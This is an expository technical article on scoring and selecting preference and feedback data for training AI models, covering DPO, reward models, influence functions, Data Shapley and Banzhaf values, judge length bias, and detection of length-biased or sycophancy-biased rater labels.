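# Risks of Selecting Oversight Data by Its Effect on Training

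## How feedback data is scored by its effect on training

Oversight data is the feedback that developers use to train an AI model toward the behaviour they intend. A rater may mark the better of two answers, write an answer for the model to imitate, criticise an answer, or give it a numerical reward. A language model acquires most of its knowledge before this training, from very large amounts of ordinary text. Oversight data is much smaller in quantity, but it strongly influences whether the finished system follows instructions, gives truthful answers and declines dangerous requests.

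Much of this feedback is faulty, so developers curate it. The obvious way is to inspect the labels. According to *First-Order In-Context Shapley* (2026), a proposal for auditing such data, the usual tools are removing near-duplicates, filtering with a language model and having people relabel the data. Developers can also train on the data, see whether the model improves, and keep only what helped. This is attractive because nobody has to reread every example, and because improvement is what the developer wanted. The risk is that improvement is always judged on a particular measure, and an example can raise or lower that measure for reasons that have little to do with whether its label is right.

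### The keep-or-drop loop

Selection by effect has four parts. The candidate data is the pool of feedback from which the developer chooses. The learner is the model that will train on the chosen feedback, with its existing size and abilities. The training method is the procedure that produces a new model from the learner and some data. The validation set contains the held-out examples on which the developer tests the new model.

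A developer trains the learner on some of the candidates, or estimates what such training would do, and measures the outcome on the validation set. The developer then scores each candidate by its contribution to that outcome and trains the final model on the high scorers. Some teams repeat the process with fresh data or with the new model as the learner.

A change to any of the four parts can change the scores. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) argue that an example has no single value that applies in every setting, and they use medical records to illustrate this. One patient's record may matter more to a logistic regression than to a neural network, and its value may change if the task shifts from predicting whether heart disease will occur to predicting the age at which it starts. A record also adds less when the training data already contains many like it.

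Current versions of the loop use the validation set at different points. *GradAlign* (2026), a method for choosing reinforcement learning problems, uses a small trusted validation set to set a target direction for changes to the model's parameters. It scores each candidate by how closely the candidate's own training step aligns with that direction, then trains on the top-ranked fraction. *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) instead ranks examples by how difficult they are for the model and keeps the easiest share. An outside benchmark can then help the developer decide how large that share should be. Because the benchmark informs only the size of the share and never scores individual examples, it is less able to select particular labels, though it still influences how many difficult examples are kept.

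### Preference pairs and how models train on them

Much of the research on selection concerns preference pairs, each made up of a prompt x and two answers. A person or another model marks one answer as better (the chosen answer, y⁺) and the other as worse (the rejected answer, y⁻). To build UltraFeedback, a public dataset used repeatedly in this research, Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023) collected four model answers to each of about 64,000 instructions and had GPT-4 score them. Its labels therefore reflect GPT-4's preferences rather than a person's.

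Supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the simplest training method, raises the probability that the model assigns to each answer in the data, one token at a time. It does not use rejected answers. Preference training usually starts from a model that has already been through SFT.

The older way to use preference pairs takes two stages. In the first, developers train a reward model, which gives any answer y to a prompt x a score r(x, y). The model turns a difference in scores into a probability that one answer beats the other:

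P(y⁺ beats y⁻) = σ( r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻) ), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ).

Training minimises −log of that probability over all the pairs, which pushes the chosen answer's score above the rejected one's. The second stage trains the policy, the language model that the whole process is meant to produce. The policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point.

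*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced a method, DPO for short, that skips the separate reward model and trains the policy on the pairs themselves. Write π for the policy and π₀ for a frozen copy of its starting version. The loss on one pair is −log σ(m), where

m = β · log( π(y⁺|x) / π₀(y⁺|x) ) − β · log( π(y⁻|x) / π₀(y⁻|x) ).

The implicit reward margin, m, measures how far training has moved the policy from its starting version toward the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, scaled by the constant β. At the start of training, π equals π₀, so m is zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.693.

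The margin can be positive even when the policy is still more likely to write the rejected answer than the chosen one. Suppose the chosen answer was a hundred times less probable than the rejected one before training and is ten times less probable afterwards. The margin is then β · log 10, which is positive.

The margin also determines how much each pair changes the policy. *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows that the training step from a pair with margin m is proportional to β(1 − σ(m)). The step is close to zero when the margin is large and positive, and largest when the margin is strongly negative, meaning the policy has moved against the label. This holds whether the policy or the label is wrong.

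After training, a model's open-ended answers are often evaluated by an LLM judge, a language model that decides which of two answers is better. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) found that strong LLM judges agreed with people more than 80% of the time, about as often as human experts agreed with one another. AlpacaEval 2, a benchmark used in many selection experiments, has a GPT-4 Turbo judge compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, and statistically corrects for answer length.

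### Utility functions and data values

To compare subsets of the data, researchers use a utility function v, which assigns a number v(S) to every possible training subset S. For classification, v(S) is commonly the validation accuracy of a model trained on S, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2024) state in *Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks*. Other choices are the negative of the validation loss or a win rate from an LLM judge. The value of v(S) depends on all four parts of the loop, because S comes from the candidate data, and the learner, training method and validation set determine its score.

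Ideally, the developer would choose the subset of a given size with the highest v. Testing every subset is infeasible because there are about 10²⁹ ways to choose 50 examples from 100, and each subset would need its own training run. Practical methods instead compute a data value for each example and keep the examples with the highest values. Three such values are common in the literature.

The leave-one-out value asks what happens when one example i disappears from the full dataset D:

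LOO(i) = v(D) − v(D∖{i}).

Leave-one-out scoring values each example by how much removing it changes the result of training. The score is easy to interpret but takes a lot of compute, since every example requires another training run. It also undervalues duplicates. If the data contains two copies of the same helpful example, removing either one changes nothing, so both get a value of zero.

The influence function estimates the leave-one-out value without retraining. Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, brought it from robust statistics into modern machine learning. The idea is to ask how the trained parameters would shift if one example counted for slightly less, and how that shift would alter the validation loss. With v as the negative of the validation loss, and the sign arranged so that helpful examples score above zero, the estimate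 is

influence(i) = (1/n) · ∇L(V)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(i).

Here n is the number of training examples, ∇ℓ(i) is the gradient of the training loss on example i, ∇L(V) is the gradient of the loss on the validation set, and H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. If the two gradients point the same way, a step that lowers the loss on the example also lowers the validation loss, and the example counts as helpful. The Hessian adjusts for how much the loss on the rest of the data would rise if the parameters changed.

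The derivation assumes that the loss is strictly convex, with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. For a logistic regression on images of handwritten digits, which meets both conditions, Koh and Liang's estimates closely matched the results of actual retraining. Large language models meet neither condition, and their Hessians are far too big to invert. Zhang and colleagues use a common shortcut, treating the Hessian as the identity matrix, which leaves a plain dot product between the two gradients. This saves a lot of computation but can distort the estimates. When Koh and Liang left out the Hessian in a task that separated 1s from 7s, every training image with the test image's label appeared helpful, although many were harmful.

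The Shapley value, which Ghorbani and Zou carried over from the theory of cooperative games under the name Data Shapley, averages an example's contribution over every possible set of companions:

φ(i) = (1/n) · Σ ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ) / C(n−1, |S|), summed over all subsets S of D∖{i}.

C(n−1, |S|) is the number of subsets of the same size as S, so each subset size gets equal weight in the average. The same number can be found by adding the examples one at a time, recording how much v changes when i is added, and averaging that change over all possible orders. The two duplicates from before now split the credit equally, because the copy added first gets the credit and each copy comes first in half of the orders.

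Ghorbani and Zou argue for this formula on grounds of fairness. An example that never changes performance should get a value of zero, and two examples that always contribute equally should get the same value. If the overall score is a sum of separate scores, an example's value should be the sum of its values under each score. Up to a constant factor, only the Shapley formula meets all three conditions. Computing it exactly requires v for every subset, so in practice they estimate it by sampling random orders, adding examples in each order until v is close to its value on the full dataset. However, dividing credit fairly is a different goal from finding the best subset, and Wang and colleagues show that the examples with the highest Shapley values need not form a good training set.

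Researchers keep developing approximations that need less compute. *First-Order In-Context Shapley* avoids training by placing examples in the model's prompt and measuring how the model's predictions on similar examples change.

The sign convention for these scores varies between papers. Koh and Liang compute how the test loss changes when an example is given more weight, so a positive score marks a harmful example. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, do the same for reward models, and *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) gives the same interpretation. Zhang and colleagues use the opposite sign, so a positive score marks a helpful example. From here on, a higher score always means a more helpful example, and scores that follow Koh and Liang's convention appear with their sign reversed.

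### Correct, easy to learn and useful

Three properties of a label are easy to run together, and most of the trouble with selection by effect comes from doing so.

A label is correct if a competent judge with enough time and information would give it. Correctness therefore depends on the prompt and the two answers, not on any model or training run. This definition can be hard to apply. Yeh, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Challenges and Future Directions of Data-Centric AI Alignment*, examined sources of unreliable labels in a sample of Anthropic-HH, a public dataset of human preferences. Some labels were plain mistakes, as when a user asked for date ideas other than board games and the rater chose the answer about board games. Other pairs depended on personal taste or on missing facts about the user. Raters also weighed different criteria, or applied different thresholds to the same criterion.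 In a further group, both answers were harmful or both were wrong, and the rater had no way to reject both. For pairs like those, there may be no correct label. Among the pairs on which the study's annotators disagreed, differing thresholds accounted for 37%, differing criteria for 29% and subjectivity for 28%, so simple error seems to explain little of the disagreement.

A label is easy to learn if a given model, under a given training method, fits it early and reliably. For DPO, Gao and colleagues measure this with the learned step, the earliest training step after which the implicit reward margin on a held-out pair stays above 0.4. Finding it requires checking the model after every update, so they also use a proxy that takes less compute. They train on half of the data, compute the DPO loss on the other half, and average over three runs. Pairs with low loss count as easy, and neither measure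 involves a judgment of whether the labels are right.

Many easy labels are correct, but a label can also be easy to learn because it agrees with a shortcut. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) measured how confidently reward models separated each training pair over several passes through the data, and checked how often the chosen answer in each confidence band was the longer one. Most pairs stayed near zero confidence. When the models confidently agreed with the label, the chosen answer was mostly the longer one. When they confidently contradicted it, the chosen answer was usually the shorter one, and the models had scored the longer one higher. Ease of learning in these datasets thus partly tracked length, a surface feature.

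A label is useful to this model now if including it raises v. Data values measure this usefulness, which depends on the learner, the method, the validation set and the other data. A correct label may not be useful because the model has already learned what it teaches, because the model can't learn it, or because learning it lowers the model's score on the validation set.

### A worked example

A very small reward model shows how much the three can differ. Its one input is which of the two answers is longer, and its one parameter is w. It scores the longer answer w and the shorter answer zero, so for every pair, its probability that the longer answer is better is σ(w).

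The training data is 100 preference pairs, all correctly labelled. The longer answer is better in 70 pairs and the shorter in 30. The training loss is −70 · log σ(w) − 30 · log(1 − σ(w)), where σ(w) is the predicted probability that the longer answer is better. The loss is lowest when σ(w) matches the proportion in the data, 0.70. Dropping 20 of the 30 pairs in which the shorter answer is better leaves 80 pairs, of which 70 favour the longer answer, and the probability rises to 0.875.

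Whether this was an improvement depends on who labelled the validation set. Suppose first that hurried raters labelled it and always marked the longer answer. Then suppose that careful raters labelled it, and that their correct labels split 70/30 like the original data. Log loss is the average of −log of the probability the model gave to the marked answer, so lower is better.

| Validation set | Log loss, all 100 pairs | Log loss, 20 pairs dropped | Accuracy, either way |
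|---|---|---|---|
| Hurried raters, always the longer answer | 0.357 | 0.134 | 100% |
| Correct labels, 70/30 split | 0.611 | 0.717 | 70% |

Dropping 20 correct labels cuts the loss on the hurried raters' set by more than half, so the loop would count those labels as harmful. The same deletion makes the model worse on the correct set, which means the labels were useful. Accuracy does not change on either set, because the model picks the longer answer every time at both 0.70 and 0.875. A developer who measured only accuracy would judge the 20 labels worthless and might drop them to save money.

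If the developer keeps the 20 pairs but flips their labels, so that they wrongly favour the longer answer, the model's probability becomes 0.90 and the loss on the hurried set falls to 0.105. That is lower than the loss with the 20 pairs removed, which is itself lower than the loss with their correct labels. The hurried raters are not especially bad by ordinary standards, since they would be right 70% of the time on pairs with this 70/30 split.

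On the hurried set, the leave-one-out value of a single "shorter is better" pair is −0.010. The influence function gives the same figure, with a validation gradient of −0.3, a training gradient of 0.7, a Hessian of 0.21 and n = 100. On the correct set, the influence of every pair is exactly zero, because the trained model is already at the best possible point for a 70/30 split and the validation gradient is therefore zero. Retraining without one such pair raises the loss by about 0.0001. Twenty times that is 0.002, but removing all 20 together raises the loss by 0.106. Scores that are accurate for single examples can therefore badly understate the effect of deleting a group of similar ones.

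The result also depends on which model is being trained. A larger reward model that reads the text might learn what made the 30 shorter answers better, perhaps that the long ones were padded. It could then fit all 100 labels, and the 20 pairs would be among the most informative in the set. They are hard for the one-parameter model only because it has no input that could explain them.

Real datasets lean toward length less heavily than 70/30. Singhal and colleagues found that always picking the longer answer matches the label for 55.7% of pairs in WebGPT, a set of human-labelled answers to open questions, 59.6% in a set drawn from Stack Exchange votes, and 63.1% in RLCD, a set of synthetic dialogues. They also did roughly the reverse of the deletion in the example, discarding pairs until longer and shorter winners were balanced. Reward-model accuracy fell on all three datasets. On Stack Exchange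 it fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained with the balanced reward model won 57% of comparisons against the standard one, according to simulated raters built from language models. On RLCD the balanced version won 44%. A loop that scored data by reward-model accuracy would have rejected balancing on all three datasets, while one that scored it by the final policy would have accepted it for Stack Exchange. Balancing also shrank the datasets, which may explain part of the lost accuracy.

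Early LLM judges behaved fairly similarly to the hurried rater, favoring longer answers. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) reports that one model's win rate on the original benchmark rose from 22.9% when it was asked for concise answers to 64.3% when it was asked for detailed ones. After a correction for length, the range narrowed to 41.9% to 51.6%. A developer who selected data by the uncorrected win rate could have raised that rate substantially with pairs that only taught the model to be verbose.

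Length bias is harder to characterise in newer judges. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models on pairs in which one answer was a padded version of the other, so a fair judge should call a tie. The share of verdicts for the longer answer minus the share for the shorter ranged from +0.44 for Llama 3.3-70B to −0.12 for Claude Sonnet 4, which tended to favour the shorter answer. In *Reliability without Validity* (2026), by contrast, all 21 judges tested on a standard set of chat questions showed a length bias below 0.011, though that figure comes from a single rubric and the paper warns against generalising from it. Length bias may therefore be declining, at least for some judges and some tasks.

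Formatting currently looks like the more serious problem. Four of Soumik's five judges strongly favoured answers in markdown, with headings and bullet points, over plain prose with the same content (scores of +0.40 to +0.76). On a sample of 30 such pairs, those four chose markdown 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

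## Data Shapley: when scores find bad labels and when they match chance

### Finding corrupted labels

Researchers usually test a data-scoring method by corrupting some labels on purpose, so that they know exactly which are wrong, and checking whether the corrupted examples get the lowest scores. Ghorbani and Zou ran this test on three datasets when they proposed Data Shapley, which averages an example's contribution over all possible sets of other training examples. They flipped 600 of 3,000 labels in a spam dataset and used a naive Bayes model. They also flipped 100 of 1,000 labels in each of two image datasets, using logistic regression for flower photographs and a small neural network for clothing images, where the task was to tell T-shirts and tops from shirts.

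They then inspected the training examples from the lowest value upwards, as someone repairing the dataset would. The corrupted labels turned up early in all three cases, and earlier than with leave-one-out scores. Leave-one-out worked reasonably well for the flowers, but for the spam and the clothes it did about as well as inspecting examples in random order.

Data Shapley also helped with errors that nobody had introduced deliberately. Ghorbani and Zou collected 1,155 pictures of seven kinds of skin lesion by searching for the names on Google Images, which they expected to return many mislabelled and irrelevant images. They scored each picture by its effect on accuracy over 400 images that experts had labelled. After they dropped the pictures with negative values and weighted the rest in proportion to their values, accuracy on a further 400 expert-labelled images rose from 29.6% to 37.8%.

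However, a negative value did not always mean that a label was wrong. In another experiment, a model classified faces as male or female. Only 21% of the training photographs showed women, while the validation photographs were balanced by sex and skin colour. Every training image with a negative value showed a man, and the top fifth of values all belonged to images of women. Men were overrepresented in the training set compared with the validation set, and nothing suggests that their labels were worse. Accuracy rose from 84.1% to 91.5% after the adjustment.

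Something similar may explain why one of 22 British health centres, in Nottingham, had a negative value in a colon cancer prediction task. Age was the strongest predictor overall, but at that centre diagnosed and healthy patients did not differ significantly in age. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this unusual pattern made the centre's data harmful to the model, even though its records could have been entirely accurate.

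### When picking the top scores is optimal

Wang and colleagues prove that Data Shapley selects perfectly under one condition. Suppose a dataset consists of k clean examples and some bad ones. Take any training subset S and add one more example to it, either a bad example i or a clean example j. The condition is that the clean one is always at least as useful:

v(S ∪ {i}) ≤ v(S ∪ {j}), for every bad i, every clean j and every S that contains neither.

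If swapping a bad example for a clean one never lowers utility, the k examples with the highest Shapley values form the best training set of size k.

The proof starts from the difference between the Shapley values of j and i, which is a positively weighted sum of the differences v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S ∪ {i}). It follows that no bad example can outscore a clean one. Any set of k examples other than the clean set must contain some bad ones. Replacing these one at a time with the missing clean examples never lowers utility and ends with the clean set, so no other set of k examples has higher utility.

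Wang and colleagues' experiments with logistic regression fit the theorem. For each dataset, they flipped varying shares of the labels, estimated Shapley values from 40,000 subsets, and compared the highest-scoring examples with 50,000 random subsets of the same size. When they had flipped many labels, the highest-scoring examples matched or beat the best random subset. When they had flipped none, the highest-scoring examples did about as well as an average random subset and much worse than the best one. The test favored Data Shapley, because they measured the results on the same validation set used to compute the scores.

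Feedback data comes closest to meeting the condition when raters occasionally make careless errors, such as clicking the wrong button, while the validation labels are right and the model can learn from the correct labels. Randomly flipped labels simulate these errors well but poorly represent raters applying different standards, which seemed to be the more common source of disagreement in the Anthropic-HH sample.

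A correct label that the model can't fit breaks the condition, even if every validation label is correct. An example uses the earlier one-parameter reward model, whose only input is which answer is longer, and the correct validation set in which the longer answer is better 70% of the time. If S contains ten correctly labelled pairs, six in which the longer answer is better and four in which the shorter one is, the model trained on S gives the longer answer a probability of 0.60, and its validation loss is 0.632.

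If we add an eleventh pair in which the shorter answer is better, and label it correctly, the probability drops to 0.545 and the loss rises to 0.661. If the rater wrongly marks the longer answer as better, the probability rises to 0.636 and the loss falls to 0.620. The wrong label is more useful here because the correct one can only push this model towards shorter answers, and S already contains too many pairs that favour them.

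If even one such subset exists, the guarantee no longer applies. Data Shapley may still choose well, because the condition is sufficient rather than necessary, and the correct label may still score higher when averaged over all subsets. The guarantee also covers only training sets whose size equals the number of clean examples, which a developer with real data doesn't know.

Wang and colleagues have a second guarantee, which covers selections of every size. It applies if utility has the form v(S) = f(w₀ + Σ wᵢ), where the sum runs over the examples in S and f is an increasing function. Each example then has a fixed weight, regardless of which other examples are in S, and the Shapley values rank the examples by weight. Few real utility functions have exactly this form, so Wang and colleagues suggest fitting a function of this form to the utilities already computed and using the error of the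 fit to predict how well selection will work. They tried this on 200 noisy versions of each dataset. A small error generally went with good selection, while a large error occurred with both good and bad results. The prediction takes little extra computation once the utilities exist, but computing the utilities takes tens of thousands of training runs, which is easy with logistic regression and requires a very large amount of computation with a language model.

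### Why the scores can be no better than guessing

Wang and colleagues show that, without some such restriction on the utility function, Shapley values may carry no information about which of two training sets is better. A developer might have to decide whether a subset S₁ is at least as useful as another subset S₂, knowing only the Shapley value of every example. The developer may use any decision rule, including a random one.

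Two rates describe how good the rule is. The true-negative rate is its chance of being right when S₁ is at least as useful, and the true-positive rate is its chance of being right when S₁ is less useful. Both are worst cases over all possible utility functions. The theorem states that

true-negative rate + true-positive rate ≤ 1.

A coin toss already achieves ½ + ½ = 1.

Data Shapley scores can match chance because the Shapley formula discards most of the utility function. A dataset of 20 examples has more than a million non-empty subsets, each with its own utility, and the formula reduces them all to 20 scores. Very different utility functions can therefore produce identical scores. Wang and colleagues prove that for any list of scores and any two different subsets S₁ and S₂, neither of them empty or the full dataset, one utility function with those scores makes S₁ at least as good as S₂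 and another makes S₂ better. A decision rule that uses only the scores can't distinguish the two functions. If it answers that S₁ is less useful with probability p, it is right with probability p under one function and 1 − p under the other, so under at least one of them it is right no more than half the time.

Their smallest example has three sources of data and a validation set split equally among three kinds of material, A, B and C. Utility is the share of the validation set that the model gets right. In the "separate" world, each source covers a different kind. In the "overlapping" world, sources 1 and 2 both cover A and B, and source 3 covers C.

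| Sources in the training set | Utility, separate | Utility, overlapping |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 1 and 2 | 2/3 | 2/3 |
| 1 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 2 and 3 | 2/3 | 1 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of each source** | **1/3** | **1/3** |

In the separate world, each source adds 1/3 no matter when it joins, so its Shapley value is 1/3. In the overlapping world, source 3 still always adds 1/3. Source 1 adds 2/3 if it joins before source 2 and nothing if it joins after. Each case occurs in half of the possible orders, so source 1's Shapley value is also 1/3, and the same reasoning gives 1/3 for source 2.

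Suppose the sources are three teams of raters and the developer can afford two. All three teams have the same score in both worlds. Any two will do in the separate world, but in the overlapping world, choosing teams 1 and 2 leaves a third of the validation set uncovered, and the scores don't show this.

Wang and colleagues extend the theorem to leave-one-out values, to the Banzhaf value (an alternative average described below), and to any other average of marginal contributions whose weights meet a certain consistency condition across dataset sizes. The Banzhaf value also gives every source 1/3 in both worlds. Leave-one-out values differ between the two worlds, because sources 1 and 2 get zero in the overlapping one. They have to differ, since the gap between two sources' leave-one-out values equals the gap in utility between the sets that remain after removing each source. Comparisons between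 sets that lack one example each are therefore an exception to the extended theorem. This exception is of little help to a developer who wants to drop half of the data, because leave-one-out scores involve no sets of that size.

The theorem also allows for every conceivable utility function, including many that no learner could produce. It rules out a general guarantee but does not show how often real training data causes the problem.

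### Selecting for coverage

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, try to answer that by examining validation accuracy. It is an average over many validation examples, often from different classes or subgroups, and a training example may help with some of them and not with others. Tian and colleagues describe these as different roles. A Shapley value for overall accuracy adds up an example's contributions to all of the roles, so examples with equal scores can have very different strengths. In one dataset, Tian and colleagues found two training examples that both had a value of 0.0036, but when the scores were broken down by validation example, the correlation between them was only 0.176.

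Picking the highest-scoring examples one by one also causes problems because it ignores what the set already contains. Two copies of the same example have the same score, so if one is selected, the other probably is too. If examples from one class have the highest scores, the selected set may contain only that class.

Their repair, called NASH, works as follows:

1. Compute a separate Shapley value for each training example on each validation example. This needs no extra training runs, because overall accuracy is already an average over the validation examples.
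2. For a candidate training set M and a validation example x, add up the values on x of everything in M. Call the total û(x, M).
3. Look for the set M that maximises −Σ exp(−λ · û(x, M)), where the sum runs over all validation examples and λ is a positive constant. The method builds M greedily, adding whichever example raises this objective most.

The exponential creates diminishing returns. Once a validation example has a high total, more support for it adds very little, so the method next picks training examples that help validation examples whose totals are still low.

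The three-source example shows why this works. In the overlapping world, sources 1 and 2 each have a value of ½ on A and on B and zero on C, while source 3 has a value of 1 on C. Choosing sources 1 and 2 gives totals of 1, 1 and 0, and choosing 1 and 3 gives ½, ½ and 1. With λ = 1, the objective is −1.74 for sources 1 and 2 and −1.58 for sources 1 and 3, so NASH selects 1 and 3. Their objective is higher by (1 − e^(−λ/2))², which is positive for any λ above zero. In the separate world, all pairs correctly tie.

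NASH assumes that if adding a training example sometimes turns a wrong answer on a given validation example into a right one, it never does the reverse. Tian and colleagues checked this on one dataset by sampling 10,000 additions for each pair of training and validation examples. The violation rate was at most 0.16% for any training example. That is encouraging, but most additions change nothing and so can't count as violations.

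In the paper's main comparison, NASH gave higher validation accuracy than Data Shapley and random selection at every training set size. The tasks ranged from logistic regression on small tables of data to fine-tuning language models up to Llama 2 7B, a fairly small model from 2023. When Tian and colleagues flipped up to 30% of the training labels, Data Shapley improved relative to random selection, as the swap condition would predict, but NASH still did better. Once the Shapley values were available, choosing 10,000 of 20,000 training examples against 5,000 validation examples took about 53 seconds. So poor results on clean data seem to come largely from a fixable problem in how developers combine the scores.

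The evidence is less direct for oversight data because these experiments used classification and regression tasks, not preference training. The small-table experiments also had 2,000 validation examples and a training pool of 200, whereas developers of language models usually have far more feedback than trusted validation data. NASH could also be more exposed to validation errors than plain Data Shapley. A validation example with a wrong label will tend to have a low total, since correct training data worsens performance on it, and the objective gives the most weight to raising low totals.

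### What makes the scores unstable

Data values are also hard to rely on if they change whenever someone recomputes them. One cause is that neural networks start from random parameters and process the data in random order, so training on the same subset gives a slightly different accuracy each time. Adding one example to a large subset usually changes accuracy by less than this random variation.

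In *Data Banzhaf*, Wang and Jia (2022) measured the effect by valuing images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, five times with different random seeds. They compared the rankings by Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average correlation was 0.001 for leave-one-out and 0.038 for Data Shapley. For any cut-off up to half the images, fewer than 10% of the top-ranked images stayed at the top in all five runs, and the same was true at the bottom. Five random rankings would agree on about 6% of the top half.

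Their proposed solution is the Banzhaf value, another average of marginal contributions from the theory of cooperative games:

β(i) = (1/2ⁿ⁻¹) · Σ ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ), summed over all subsets S of D∖{i}.

Data Shapley weights all subset sizes equally, so the few very small and very large subsets count heavily. The Banzhaf value weights every subset equally, which spreads the noise much more evenly. Its average rank correlation between runs was 0.856.

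Wang and Jia also prove that no comparable average is more robust. For two examples whose effects on utility differ, on average, by at least τ at every subset size, the safety margin is the smallest total disturbance to the utilities that could reverse the order of the examples. It is τ for leave-one-out, less than τ(n − 1) for Data Shapley, and τ · 2^(n/2 − 1) for the Banzhaf value. If noise shifts each of the 2ⁿ utilities by about σ, the total disturbance is about σ · 2^(n/2). The Banzhaf order is safe as long as σ is below τ/2, whatever the dataset's size. For the other two values, the total disturbance grows much faster with n than the margin does. These margins assume worst-case noise, so ordinary noise may do less damage.

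Stable scores aren't necessarily good at finding errors. Wang and Jia flipped 10% of the labels in 13 datasets and flagged the lowest-scoring 10% of examples as suspect. They report F1 scores, which combine the share of flagged examples that are mislabeled with the share of mislabeled examples that were flagged. Flagging at random would score about 0.10. Leave-one-out scored between 0.07 and 0.17, close to chance on every dataset. On CIFAR-10, Data Shapley scored 0.15 and the Banzhaf value 0.22, so even the stable method missed most of the flipped labels. On a fraud dataset, Data Shapley scored 0.65 and the Banzhaf value 0.47. The Banzhaf value had the best score on six of the 13 datasets and Data Shapley on three.

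Scores also depend on the rest of the training data. In *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020) note that an example's value can be very different in two datasets that both contain it. They replace the fixed dataset with random draws from a population. An example's distributional Shapley value is the average amount it raises utility when added to a random sample, whose size is also random up to some maximum. If swapping one training example for a similar one barely affects utility, similar examples get similar values, and small changes to the population change the values only slightly.

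To test this, Ghorbani and colleagues simulated a seller who prices data by its distributional value and buyers who add it to their own datasets. The buyers then calculated ordinary Shapley values for the purchased data. The seller's and buyers' rankings generally agreed well, with a correlation of about 0.6 in the weaker cases, and their estimates of the total value roughly matched. Averaging over populations therefore helps, at least if the buyer's and seller's data come from similar populations.

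Data Shapley values don't measure correctness. Ghorbani and colleagues derive the formula for the simple task of estimating a population's mean, and find that an example has above-average value exactly when it is closer to the mean than is typical. In a survey of incomes, an accurately recorded high income would get a low value. Dropping the low scorers would remove nearly all of the highest incomes and make the estimate too low.

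Mixing in other data can also change what a model learns from the same examples. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) found training examples that had little effect alone but a strong effect when mixed with certain clean data.

The validation set is a third source of instability. Shen, Yang and Liu (2026), in *Validation-Induced Shapley Shifts*, added random noise to the inputs of validation examples without changing their labels. They used nearest-neighbour models that classified each example by the labels of the five most similar training examples. As the noise increased, the Shapley values moved closer to zero and fewer of them were positive. The pattern appeared in synthetic data and in six real datasets, including one of newsgroup posts.

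This happens because noise in a validation input changes which training examples are its nearest neighbours. Near the boundary between two classes, the new neighbours often have the other label, so positive and negative contributions cancel and the values shrink. Far from the boundary, the prediction stays the same, but credit for it spreads over different training examples, and fewer of them end up with a positive total. A developer who drops every example with a negative value would therefore drop more data if the validation inputs were noisy, even though the training labels hadn't changed. Keeping a fixed number of the highest-scoring examples would avoid that problem, unless the noise also changed the ranking.

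Shen and colleagues propose a correction that rescales the values separately for validation examples near the boundary and far from it, then shifts them until the right share is positive. This brought the noisy values much closer to the originals. But both steps use targets taken from the values on the clean validation set, which a developer with only a noisy set doesn't have. It is also unclear how well the result applies to language models, where a small change to a prompt doesn't simply swap one set of neighbours for another.

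## Influence functions used to find biased raters

Influence functions need only one trained model, so they are more practical than Data Shapley for scoring a large reward model's preference data. The strongest case for them comes from Min and colleagues, who tested whether influence functions could find the labels of raters biased towards longer answers or towards sycophantic ones, which flatter the user or agree with whatever the user believes.

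For each bias, they took 15,000 pairs from Anthropic-HH and added the bias themselves. In the length experiment, they marked the longer answer as the winner in a fifth of the pairs, which changed 6.56% of all labels. In the sycophancy experiment, they had GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro rate how sycophantic each answer was, then used the ratings to choose which labels to flip towards the more sycophantic answer. This changed 4.17% of all labels. They then fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, an openly available language model, on each altered dataset to produce a reward model.

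The validation sets were built to expose these biases. The Concise set contained 2,629 held-out pairs in which the original human label favoured the shorter answer. The Less Sycophantic set contained 171 pairs in which the label favoured the less flattering answer. A training label that teaches the reward model to prefer length for its own sake should increase the loss on the Concise set and therefore get a low score.

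### Making the computation affordable

The reward model had 42 million trainable parameters, even though Min and colleagues trained only small matrices added to Llama and left the rest of it alone. To avoid inverting a Hessian of that size, they started from an existing approximation called DataInf, which swaps the inverse of an average for an average of inverses. Each training pair d contributes a simple matrix built from its gradient v_d, and that matrix has a known inverse. Up to a constant factor, the influence of pair i becomes

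Σ ( g·u − (g·v_d)(v_d·u) / (λ + v_d·v_d) ), summed over all training pairs d,

where g is the gradient of the validation loss, u is the gradient of the loss on pair i, and λ is a small positive constant. Everything in the formula is a dot product between gradients.

Storage is then the main obstacle. One gradient takes 160 MB, so 100,000 pairs would need 15.6 TB. Min and colleagues shuffle the entries of each gradient, multiply each entry by a random +1 or −1, and sum the results into 65,536 bins. They use the same shuffle and signs for every gradient. When two entries land in the same bin, their random signs make the unwanted products cancel on average, so the dot products stay close to their original values. The compressed gradients for 100,000 pairs fit in 24.4 GB. Compression takes 11.1 hours and scoring takes 92 seconds, compared with 28.8 hours for DataInf alone. Detection is about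 equally good.

### How well the scores found bad labels

Min and colleagues report the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label scores lower than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence scores reached 0.80 for length and 0.711 for sycophancy. Four simpler scores reached at most 0.616 for length and 0.585 for sycophancy. The simpler scores were based on the reward model's uncertainty or on how far a training pair's internal activations lay from those of the validation pairs.

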